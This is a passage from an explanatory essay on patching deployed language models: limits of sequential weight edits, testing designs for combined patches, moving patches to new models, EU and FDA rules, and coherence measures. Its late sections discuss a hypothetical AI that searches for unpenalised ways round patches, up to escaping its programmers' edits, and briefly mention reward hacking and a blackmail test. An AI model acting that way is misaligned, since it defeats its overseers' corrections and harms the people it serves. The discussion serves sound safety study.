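Ren and colleagues, whose theory concerns small changes that swamp weak signals, explain the collapse differently. If every edit adds the same amount of distortion in the same weak direction, 1,000 edits cause 1,000 times the distortion of one. This is a worst case, since real edits partly cancel, but the directions also drift, which could make matters worse. With ROME, greater distortion was correlated with lower scores on all four tests of editing (correlations between −0.86 and −0.91). With AlphaEdit, a newer editor, none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

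The same edits could both damage strong directions and cause amplification in weak ones, even though the two explanations seem to conflict, because Zhang and colleagues analyse the weights and Ren and colleagues analyse the activations. The success of a remedy called REVIVE suggests that damage to the strong directions is the main cause. REVIVE removes any part of an edit that involves the strongest directions in the weights, which confines the edit to weaker ones, and the model then withstands far more edits. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the weak directions in the weights need not be the same as those in the activations.

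A feedback loop may also contribute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, found that edits enlarge the weight matrix, which makes later edits aim for larger outputs, which enlarge the matrix further. This growth is roughly exponential. If each edit made the matrix 0.5 percent larger, 1,000 edits would bring it to almost 150 times its original size, whereas adding 0.5 percent of the original size each time would bring it to only 6 times. In GPT-J, an older model, Zhang and colleagues measured one matrix's size at 105.5 before editing and 20,947 after 10,000 edits with MEMIT. With REVIVE it reached only 163. Because a remedy designed for one cause also controls the other, it is hard to say which cause matters more.

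### Edits that last longer

Several newer methods keep a model working through 10,000 to 20,000 edits. REVIVE does this by protecting the strongest directions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *Norm-Anchor Scaling* breaks the feedback loop by rescaling each edit's target output to a length typical of the unedited model.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) improves on editors such as AlphaEdit, which try to protect a model's existing knowledge by writing only in directions that knowledge doesn't use. Existing knowledge uses every direction at least slightly, so these editors treat very weak use as none, and each edit leaks a little into that knowledge. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, this leakage often exceeded MEMIT's. BetaEdit penalises leakage and takes account of earlier edits when it calculates a new one. Avoiding overlap with earlier edits keeps the total change to the weights smaller, which protects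 both the edits and the model's general ability. BetaEdit still works after 10,000 edits.

The table gives results for Llama 3 on CounterFact, a collection of false facts that researchers use to test editing. The two MEMIT runs come from different studies.

| Method | Number of edits | New answer preferred | Also on paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% |
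| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% |
| MEMIT | 20,877 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling | 20,877 | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

The new methods clearly prevent a collapse, but they do much less well in the last column. Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a ruined model would score about 50 percent by chance, as MEMIT does. The new methods score about 60 percent, much closer to chance than to the unedited model's 90. On ZsRE, another collection of facts, the corresponding score hardly fell, probably because its control questions have less in common with the edited facts and so reveal less of the damage.

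Models also lose some general ability, even with REVIVE. They kept an average of 86 percent of their performance on language tasks after 10,000 edits, whereas MEMIT alone left them with almost none after 3,000. Still, few companies would release a model that had lost 14 percent of its performance.

Ren and colleagues also use a stricter test, in which the edited model writes a full answer and another model judges its meaning. After a long series of edits to a reasoning model, AlphaEdit averaged 24 out of 100 across the four editing tests, while a system that looked up the new facts and left the weights alone averaged 60. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the usual tests, but they didn't use the newer ones. Until someone runs the longer-lasting editors through the stricter tests, looking facts up in a reference table remains the safer way to correct thousands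 of them.

### From facts to behaviour

Some methods fail long before the collapse at around 1,000 edits. This matters because a developer is more likely to need thirty corrections to behaviour than 10,000 corrections to facts. When Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model with ROME, its average accuracy on general tasks, mainly mathematics, fell by 2.7 points after 10 edits and to almost zero after 100. With MEND, which uses a trained network to calculate edits, accuracy was zero after 10. AlphaEdit did almost no damage after 100. The number of patches a model can take therefore depends heavily on the method, and a limit found for one method is a poor guide to the limit for another.

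Combining patches is also likely to be harder for behaviour than for facts. An edit about the Space Needle mostly affects text that mentions the Space Needle, so thousands of such edits can be nearly independent. A patch that makes the health assistant franker and a patch that makes it refuse less could both affect almost every conversation, so interference might become serious after a few patches instead of a thousand.

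Experiments with more complicated knowledge gave similar results. When Ren and colleagues edited descriptions of events, which involve several people, places and attributes, most methods that change weights did poorly even with a single edit and failed almost completely over a series. AlphaEdit, which had handled simple facts fairly well, did much worse. An event is very different from a habit such as flattery, but in both cases one correction has to hold across many different questions, which is what makes habits difficult to fix.

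But behavioural corrections can also support one another. When Chen and colleagues looked for training methods that reduced ten failures at once, most of the methods they tested on the larger model reduced all ten. Those were single training runs designed with all ten failures in mind, though, an advantage that separately made patches lack.

The mechanism is the main thing that carries over from the research on facts. Overlapping changes can interfere with each other, small amounts of damage can build up unnoticed before a sudden decline, and keeping track of earlier changes helps. The numbers probably don't carry over. To get better numbers, researchers would have to add behavioural patches one at a time and look for unexpected changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes software that looks for such changes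 by comparing a model's responses before and after it is modified, using broad sets of prompts about personality, truthfulness and bias. One of its three case studies examines how a series of ten ROME factual edits affects behaviour. The health assistant's developer would need the same comparison for a series of patches meant to change behaviour.

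## Testing, auditing and retiring patches

A before-and-after comparison is useful only if the developer knows exactly which versions it compared. A company can change a prompt, a filter threshold or an adapter without changing the model's name, so last week's test results may not hold for this week's combination of model and patches. For example, when Anthropic began rerouting some Fable 5 requests to another model, it removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards.

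### The audit procedure

A developer can audit a patched system in seven steps:

1. Fix the configuration. Record the exact weights, system prompt, adapters, steering strengths, filter thresholds and fallback model, and test that combination.
2. Test the target behaviour on new examples and rewordings.
3. Test unrelated behaviour, and especially harmless requests that resemble the target.
4. Run a held-out audit in situations unlike those that shaped the patches.
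5. Test the patches together.
6. Log each time a patch acts.
7. Repeat the tests after every change, including the removal of a patch.

Adapters are often misconfigured. Aharon and colleagues found that 66 percent of the public adapters they could load didn't match their declared model. They propose two quick checks. The adapter's declared model must be exactly the one under test, and the total size of its weight changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) must be above 1. One programming adapter had a total size of 0.02 and did practically nothing. The size check can't replace the first check, because two of the four adapters they considered for version 0.3 of a Mistral model were for earlier versions and still passed the size check. A cut-off of 1 might also reject a useful patch, since even an adapter of 13 numbers can change behaviour a lot. Checking whether the adapter changes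 the model's answers is safer.

The tests need questions that nobody used to build the patch. Aharon and colleagues divided a set of mathematics problems into 50 for exploring, 200 for choosing settings and 1,319 for the final result. If the health assistant's developer tries ten filter thresholds and reports the best score on the same questions, the score will overstate how well the filter works. Questions also become less useful as developers learn what is in them. Anthropic found that training on cases too similar to a test can stop that test from detecting a fault without removing the fault.

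In December 2024 the FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, issued guidance for makers of devices that contain AI. The agency recommends setting the pass mark before testing, and comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If a developer accepts any patch that lowers an assistant's benchmark score by less than one point, ten patches that each lower it by 0.8 points will all pass, and the score will have fallen by 8 points.

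Logging when patches act shows which ones act together, which never act, and whether a good answer came from the model or from a patch. The log can record which version of a patch acted without storing what the user wrote, which is important for a health assistant.

### How much testing ten patches need

Ten patches form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each patch can be on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations.

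The number of trials for each depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. After 300 trials with no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent on questions like those in the test. This guarantee is weak, because an assistant that answers 100,000 questions about medicines a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. One failure in the 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

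For a single kind of failure, testing all 45 pairs 300 times each takes 13,500 trials, and testing all 1,024 configurations 300 times each takes 307,200. If a person spends two minutes checking each answer, the pairs take 450 hours and the configurations take more than 10,000. An automated judge is much cheaper but also makes mistakes.

Even 13,500 trials are not enough, because the 95 percent confidence level applies to each pair separately. If every pair failed 1 percent of the time, about two of the 45 would pass by chance. To be 95 percent confident that no pair with a failure rate of 1 percent or more has passed, the developer needs 677 clean trials for each pair, or 30,465 in total.

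Most developers don't need all of this. If the ten patches are always on, users only encounter one configuration, and 300 trials of it give the same limit as 300 trials of an unpatched model. Testing pairs helps developers find which patches cause a problem and predict what will happen when one is removed. A reasonable compromise is to test the released combination, then again with each patch removed in turn, which takes 11 configurations and 3,300 trials.

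### Testing fewer combinations

Conditional patches reduce the amount of testing needed if their conditions rarely overlap. Suppose three of the ten patches are always on, and the other seven each respond to a different subject. If no request triggers more than one of the seven, only eight configurations occur in use: the three permanent patches alone, or with one of the seven. Testing these takes 2,400 trials. Developers have to check the log for overlaps, though, because a question about mixing antidepressants and alcohol might trigger both a patch for medicines and one for mental health. Patches that act at different points in a conversation can also affect each other, because the model reads its own earlier answers.

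When any patches can act together, the developer can test them in groups. For ten patches, the developer can set up five test configurations and switch each patch on in a different three of them. There are ten ways to choose three out of five, so each patch gets its own combination, and every configuration has six patches on. Any two patches share at least one configuration, because each is on in three of the five. Testing all 45 pairs therefore takes 1,500 trials instead of 13,500. If one configuration fails, switching off its six patches one at a time shows which ones the failure depends on. The method can miss a failure if another patch in the group conceals it, for example by filtering out the bad answer, so the developer should record the model's output before any filter acts.

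A *fractional factorial design* measures average effects with a similar trick. With three patches, A, B and C, the developer tests only four of the eight possible configurations: each patch alone, and all three together. The estimated effect of A is the average score of the two configurations that include it minus the average of the two that don't. Every result contributes to all three estimates, which saves trials but can make the estimates misleading. Suppose the assistant scores 70 with any one patch, and B and C together lower the score by 8 points. The scores are then 70, 70, 70 and 62, and the estimate for A is 66 − 70 = −4. A looks harmful although it does nothing, because the developer can't separate A's effect from the interference between B and C using only these four configurations.

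A larger fraction avoids this. For ten patches, testing a well-chosen 128 of the 1,024 configurations can separate all ten individual effects and the interference within all 45 pairs, provided that combinations of three or more patches have little additional effect. Testing each configuration 24 times takes 3,072 trials. If the assistant gives a good answer about 90 percent of the time, the margin of error for each pair's interference is about 4 percentage points. Testing the unpatched model, the ten single patches and the 45 pairs 300 times each would take 16,800 trials and leave a margin of about 7 points.

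| What the developer tests | Configurations | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| The released combination | 1 | 300 |
| The same, and again with each patch removed | 11 | 3,300 |
| Each pair on its own | 45 | 13,500 |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 307,200 |
| Three permanent patches with at most one of seven conditional ones | 8 | 2,400 |
| Five overlapping groups of six | 5 | 1,500 |
| Fractional factorial design, with 24 trials for each configuration | 128 | 3,072 |

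The factorial design is good at finding a patch that makes answers slightly worse in general, but it can easily miss rare disasters, because 24 clean trials are very weak evidence that a configuration is safe. Its assumption about larger combinations is also doubtful for language models, where three small effects can cross a threshold that two do not. The groups of six reduce this risk somewhat because they test many larger combinations.

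### What a retrained model needs

If retraining has built all the corrections into the model, there is only one configuration to test. Suppose the health assistant's developer checks 40 kinds of behaviour, with 300 trials for each. A retrained model needs 12,000 trials, however many faults the training was meant to correct. Testing all 45 pairs of ten patches on the same behaviours would take 540,000 trials.

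Retraining puts every earlier test result in doubt. The old model may have passed a test of dosage tables a hundred times, but the retrained model has different weights and might fail it. Patches seem to avoid this problem because the developer can keep the old results and test only the patch.

This advantage is smaller for patches that affect every request. Earlier results still hold for requests that a filter doesn't flag, but an instruction in the system prompt, a steering vector that is always on or a merged adapter puts all 40 results in doubt, just as retraining does. The developer may reasonably expect a one-line instruction to change less than a new round of post-training, but should still check, because Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code less wordy also made it worse at coding. Patches with a narrow trigger need the least retesting. A developer with several patches that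 are always on has much of the testing burden of retraining and also has to test pairs of patches.

### When one correction depends on another

Repeating the tests takes more work when corrections depend on each other, as in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues described. Suppose a simple model estimates the danger of a drug combination on a scale from 0 to 100, and its estimates are 10 points too low for older patients. A second model learns to add 10 for these patients. The team then fixes the error in the first model, but the second still adds 10, so the system now overestimates the danger and gives older patients needless warnings. Improving the first model has made the system worse, and every further correction stacked on top would need retraining too, which is how an improvement deadlock comes about.

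Sculley and colleagues give a related warning that when models work side by side, improving one can make the whole system worse. Suppose the health assistant has two filters, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous answers get past both. An engineer then improves one filter so that it misses only 5 percent, but the other filter misses all of those answers too. The system now lets through 5 percent of dangerous answers, five times as many as before. Testing the improved filter alone would have shown only the improvement.

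How far this applies to language models depends on the type of patch. Adapters, steering vectors, probes and weight edits work with the internal numbers of one model, so they depend on that model in the way Sculley and colleagues feared. TRACE's designers saw this when a safety adapter trained only on an undamaged model did little for a damaged one. Filters that work on text depend on the model less, though a threshold chosen for one model's answers may be wrong for another's. A prompt instruction depends on the model least, because any capable model can read it. It can still overcorrect, for example when a line asking for frankness about risks is kept for a new model that is already frank without it.

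A full deadlock also seems less likely with language models, because a developer can delete a prompt line or switch off a filter, and new models arrive often enough that developers have to review their patches. But the public evidence is about single patches on changed models, so it's unclear how ten or twenty patches would behave together.

Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. For example, another team at the company might count the assistant's warnings to decide which patients to call, and a patch that makes warnings more frequent would lengthen its call list. One remedy is to keep a frozen version of the old component until everyone who relies on it has tested the new one, but the frozen version becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both.

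### Moving patches to a new model

A developer who replaces the underlying model has to decide what to do with the patches made for the old one, which in some cases don't fit the new one. *Heirloom* (2026) considers phones that store a small personal adapter for each user. In the upgrades it examines, the new model has fewer layers, and three in every four of them use a different kind of attention with different matrices. Its vocabulary is also larger and numbers the tokens differently, so the old adapter has few matching places to attach to. *Heirloom* instead learns from the old personalised model, without keeping the user's original labelled examples.

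When the new model has the same design, the old adapter will load, which can be more dangerous than a failure to load. In *ReLoRA* (2026), researchers continued pretraining LLaMA-3.1-8B and then attached adapters made for the earlier version. The adapters worked less well than before, but the updated model still did better with them than without. The loss depended on the kind of update. Keeping part of the benefit may be acceptable for an adapter that improves a model's summaries, but a safety adapter that has lost half its effect is a bigger problem. It still loads without an error and produces some refusals, so a quick check might miss the loss.

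Steering vectors also lose part of their effect when they are moved to a related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this with vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In three groups of models, vectors from the instruction-following version gave the pretrained version 28 to 38 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from a version specialised in mathematics gave it 32 percent of that gain in one group and 74 percent in another. Moving a vector can therefore be an easy way to improve a model, but it is not a reliable way to maintain a promised level of safety. If a vector reduced missed warnings from 20 to 5 percent on the old model, and a third of that benefit survived the move, the new model would still miss 15 percent.

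Han and Takahashi note that earlier studies disagree about refusal directions. One found that they transfer poorly from a pretrained model to its post-trained version, while another found them stable enough to use across different fine-tuned versions. Their own measurements also suggest that related models don't all need the same correction, so a patch of fixed strength would be too weak for some and unnecessary for others. Among fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one scored 14 points lower on safety than the official model and another scored 6 points higher.

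Researchers are also working on ways to transfer patches between models. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the strongest parts of two models' weight matrices so that an adapter made for one can be used on the other, without any training or data. It reports strong transfer between the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns a matrix A and a fixed shift p that map a small model's activations to those of a larger one in the same family, so a steering vector v becomes Av + p. This could help if running the larger model takes a lot of compute. Otherwise it is usually simpler to calculate a new vector from the original contrasting examples, which is quick. Developers should therefore keep the examples and tests behind a patch, which will probably remain useful for longer than the patch itself.

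| Patch | What usually happens when the model changes | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | It still works, but may be unnecessary or too strong | Test with and without it |
| Filter that reads text | It still works, but its error rates may change | Measure them again and adjust the threshold |
| Probe or steering vector | It fits only if the activations have the same size, and loses accuracy even then | Calculate a new one |
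| Adapter | It loads on a model of the same design but works less well | Train it again from the saved data |
| Weight edit | The new weights don't contain it | Check whether the new model still has the fault |

### Retiring a patch

Instead of moving a patch, a developer can make it unnecessary, which is also how Sculley and colleagues would avoid a correction cascade. The developer trains the patch's effect into the next version, removes the patch, and tests the new model.

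The patched model can supply much of the training data. If a steering vector makes the health assistant warn people properly, the developer can collect the answers it gives with the vector on, remove those that show side effects, and train the next model on the rest. The developer can use the log of when the patch acted to find the requests that matter. Some of these requests should be kept out of training and used to test whether the new model has learned to warn people or has only memorised the answers.

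The decision then depends on four measurements, since both models need testing with the patch on and off. The numbers here are invented:

| | Dangerous combinations missed | Harmless questions that get a needless warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, patch off | 12% | 2% |
| Old model, patch on | 3% | 4% |
| New model, patch off | 3% | 2% |
| New model, patch on | 2% | 9% |

The developer should remove the patch, because the new model does as well without it as the old one did with it, and the patch now mainly adds needless warnings. Each figure is based on 300 questions, so the difference between 2 and 3 percent could easily be chance, though the difference between 2 and 9 percent is unlikely to be. If the new model had missed 8 percent without the patch, the developer should have kept the patch and adjusted it.

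A developer who tests only with the patch on won't find this out. It is also a mistake to retire a correction because the cause has gone without checking that the behaviour has gone too. Behaviour can outlast its cause, as happened with the goblins.

Old patches are a risk even when they seem to do nothing. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. They advise looking regularly for experimental branches to remove, since teams often use only a few. But removal can also be dangerous. In another of their examples, a company changes its product numbers and leaves both sets in a model. A year later somebody deletes the old numbers, unaware that the model still relies on them for some products. Removing an instruction about dosages from the health assistant could cause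 a similar problem if a later filter was tuned to work with it. Testing the system with each patch removed in turn would reveal this beforehand, and switching the patch off for a small share of users first would limit the damage if the tests missed it.

Some patches should stay. A filter against requests for biological weapons is useful even if the model has learned to refuse them, because two defences are harder to defeat than one. Facts that change often, such as a helpline number, also belong in a prompt or a reference table, where the company can update them in minutes.

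### Which changes need a new assessment

Regulators differ on when a modified model needs a new assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, much depends on who makes the change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run, and count everything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. So if Anthropic patches Claude or gives it a new round of post-training, the result isn't legally a new model, although the duty to assess the most capable models for serious risks continues throughout their lives.

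Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its modification. The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines.

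No patch described so far comes close to the one-third threshold. Even Olmo 3's complete post-training took about 16 percent of the total training time. A low threshold would burden thousands of small companies. Computation is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, since an adapter can remove a model's refusals with very little of it. The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and says it may change its approach.

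Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, signatories must update their safety report on a model if something materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable, such as further post-training, new tools or changes in how other systems use the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. The report must also describe the limits of each safety measure. The Code's example is training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later cases harder to find. Replacing the fallback model for dangerous requests might count as a material change, even though it leaves the main model's weights alone, while adding a line about goblins would hardly count.

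The FDA allows makers of AI devices to get some changes approved in advance. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. For plans with several changes, the December 2024 edition recommends that the maker compare the device with each change alone to the device with none, explain how one change affects another, and describe their combined effect. If a change fails its test and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out.

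Of these rules, the FDA's come closest to the audit described above, and AI companies could adopt the same practice voluntarily. But a plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw. If the company sold its health assistant as a medical device, it could plan to add new drugs to a reference table every month. A fix for an unexpected fault would fall outside the plan, and if the fix could significantly affect safety, the company would probably have to make a new submission before patients could benefit from it.

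## Whether patches make a system's goals harder to describe

A health assistant with ten patches could pass every test in its audit and still surprise its developer in an untested situation. A good description of the assistant's aims should prevent most such surprises by letting people predict what it will do. A developer needs a measure of coherence to find out whether patches make that description longer or less accurate, but two published measures each miss some of the damage patches could do.

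### Measuring inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, whose work on steady and random failures came up earlier, measure how much of a model's error is inconsistent. They usually give a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues use the term *error-incoherence* for the share of the error that comes from variance.

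Suppose the health assistant rates the danger of a drug combination from 0 to 1, and the right rating is 0.9. Its ratings average 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09. They typically fall about 0.17 to either side of the average, which gives a variance of 0.03. The total error is 0.12, and error-incoherence is 0.03 / 0.12, or 25 percent. The other 75 percent of the error comes from consistently underrating the danger.

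In every setting tested, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had mixed effects. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and perhaps less. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, though an agent can't do this with irreversible actions.

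Critics object that error-incoherence does not measure incoherence of aims. A program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, while an excellent model can score close to 100 percent if its few mistakes are random. Suppose a patch reduces the squared bias in the example from 0.09 to 0.01 and the variance from 0.03 to 0.02. The error falls by three quarters, but error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 percent, so anyone who read the rise as a loss of coherence would reject a good patch. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that it needs tasks with a well-defined right answer.

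The measure can also miss inconsistency caused by a patch, because it is calculated by repeating one question, not by comparing answers to equivalent questions. Suppose a conditional patch is triggered by "Can I take these two together?" but not by "I've just had both, is that fine?" The assistant always warns the first user and never warns the second. Its answers to each question don't vary, so error-incoherence is zero.

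A developer can correct this by including different wordings when calculating bias and variance. If a warning counts as 1 and no warning as 0, the average over both wordings is 0.5. The squared bias and the variance are both 0.25, so error-incoherence is 50 percent. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in front of some multiple-choice questions, but that is a much smaller change than rewording the question.

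### Measuring consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how describable a model's goals are by testing whether its choices fit a single ranking. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers.

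They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, to each of the 500. Each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 0.8 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 1, and the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84 percent of the time. The more of a model's choices the formula predicts correctly, the more the model behaves as if it had one ranking.

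The formula fitted larger models better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in under 1 percent. This is good evidence that their choices aren't arbitrary.

The evidence that the ranking guides what models do is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 percent of the time. This is far above chance, but the ranking failed to predict the remaining choices.

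Pooling the two orders also hides some inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, as if it had no preference between them. Pooling is sensible for estimating a ranking, but a developer checking whether presentation affects the answer should look at the two orders separately.

A more basic limitation is that the test covers only a model's answers about imagined outcomes. The health assistant might rank "the patient learns of the danger" above everything else and still fail to give the warning. A filter on questions about medicines would probably never activate during a test about parrots and paintings, so the measure could stay the same however badly the filter worked.

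A consistent ranking may also differ from the one the developer intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference when asked directly. A description of its goals based on those answers would then be wrong.

### A before-and-after test

A developer could combine the useful parts of both measures in a test of the whole system:

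1. Before testing, write a description of the assistant's aims in about 150 words.
2. Collect 50 situations that the description should cover, and write each in six equivalent ways. Vary the wording, the language and the task around the question.
3. Add a seventh version of each situation, in which the facts have changed enough to change the right answer.
4. Run every version ten times without the new patch and ten times with it, which takes 3,500 trials each.
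5. Separate the variation within each wording from the variation between wordings.
6. Show the description to somebody who hasn't seen the results, and record how many of them this person can predict.

The fifth step can reveal damage that doesn't show up in an average. This table gives invented results for one situation where the assistant should warn the user.

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
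|---|---|---|
| Warnings on wordings 1 to 5 | 70% | 100% |
| Warnings on wording 6 | 70% | 10% |
| Average | 70% | 85% |
| Variance within wordings | 0.210 | 0.015 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.113 |

After the patch, whether the user gets a warning depends mainly on how they phrase the question. The patch would still look like a success in most tests, because it raises the average and makes the answers to any one wording much steadier. With only ten trials per wording, chance alone will produce some difference between wordings, so the developer should run the unpatched system twice to see how much.

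The last step tests whether the system's goals can still be described. Suppose the description predicts 90 percent of results before the patches and 78 percent afterwards, and that adding four exceptions brings it back to 90. Those four exceptions are a rough measure of how much the patches reduced coherence. The number of exceptions depends on who writes the description, so the same person should write both versions.

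### The case that patches blur a system's goals

A patch usually covers only the situations its designer thought of, and the line between what it covers and what it doesn't is rarely one a user would recognise. It is easier to describe a system that warns people about dangerous combinations of medicines than one that warns them if a classifier scores the question above 0.5, unless they write in Italian. Overlapping patches make this worse, because the description may need another exception for what they do together.

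A patch may also leave the old tendency in place, as it did with GPT-5.5's goblin habit. An accurate description of the system then has to cover the habit, the instruction that suppresses it, and when each prevails. Routing can require a still longer description, because the fallback model may have a different character. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue against relying on controlling a model's outputs, because they think this leaves its underlying preferences in place.

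However, a fault is also an exception that a description of the system's goals must include. Before it was patched, the health assistant was frank about dangers except when they involved two medicines. A patch that corrects exactly that fault makes the description shorter. Thirty patches could make the assistant easier to describe if they all serve the same aim and each corrects the whole of its fault. The argument that patches make goals harder to describe is therefore strongest when the fault is a symptom of a wider problem, because a patch then corrects a few visible cases and leaves similar ones uncorrected.

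### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more worrying account of what happens at that edge. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* tells a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They ban the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. After further bans, it considers paying humans to give out heroin, and then advertising it.

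Some invented scores show why this happens. Suppose the AI rates heroin at 100, cocaine at 95 and jokes at 20, and picks the highest. A penalty of 100 for heroin makes cocaine the best option. A second penalty, for cocaine, makes jokes the best option, and the AI seems fixed. Then it becomes capable enough to invent a drug that it rates at 97. Its goal hasn't changed, and the patches worked only while it had no better option that they didn't penalise. In the story, the AI eventually becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and then notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

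If this is right, the patched system still has a short description, "maximises happiness by any means not on the list". But its developers wanted a system that fits a different description, and a long record of successful patches could lead them to believe they have one.

Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem:

- The AI searches for actions that achieve a goal, or some other search is going on that can land on a similar action when one is blocked.
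- There are too many similar actions for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer who bans the centre square can check every other square.
- The programmers can't specify exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define a win.

Today's chat assistants don't clearly meet the first of these, because a model that writes one reply is not necessarily comparing plans by their results. But blocking one output can still make similar ones more likely. Suppose that at some point a model would write "goblin" with a probability of 30 percent, "gnome" with 10 percent and something ordinary with 60 percent. If the software blocks "goblin" and shares out its probability in proportion, "gnome" rises to 10 / 70, or about 14 percent. A system that always chose the highest-ranked creature available would switch to gnomes every time, but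 this model, which samples words, shifts only slightly towards them and mostly writes something harmless instead.

Arbital also describes a weak chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If the programmer bans that move, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons. This can happen even when the program has very little skill at optimising, as long as the cause of the behaviour is broader than the ban.

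A developer can tell these two explanations apart by measuring similar misbehaviour before and after the patch. It should become more common if the system searches for a way round the patch, and stay at its old rate if the patch simply covers too little. When Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test, misbehaviour in the broader audit did not fall. That result is consistent with a patch that covered too little, and it doesn't require the system to have searched for a way round it.

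The argument applies more directly to processes that involve search, such as reinforcement learning or an AI agent that keeps trying until its code passes the tests. If a developer penalises one way of cheating and continues training, the next most profitable way of cheating gets the reward. The penalty here is part of retraining, so avoiding patches alone doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the early example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. The patch was a change to the game's rules, and Eurisko found a nearby strategy several times.

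In the comments on Arbital's article, a commenter, Paul, largely accepts the logic but doubts that reasonable people will build such systems. Paul thinks any design that maximises an explicit goal while excluding a list of bad solutions is doomed for many reasons. Yudkowsky identifies the crux as whether advanced AI will search for the maximum of anything over a rich set of options. Ordinary chat assistants give little reason to expect this, but agents trained to finish long tasks give more.

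*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests a more hopeful use for patches, as examples from which a system could learn a general rule. For example, a cleaning robot might break a white vase, then a blue one once its owner forbids breaking white vases, and so on through the colours. The robot could learn from these bans not to break vases at all. More ambitiously, a robot that has learned not to vacuum the cat or bleach paintings might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

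One commenter argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that the simplest rule is sometimes a bad one. If people reward the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the examples better than any rule about vases. The essay's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it. Still, the essay's idea resembles what happens when a developer trains the next model on patched answers. *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that such training works better when the examples include reasons.

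### The case that patches keep goals clearer

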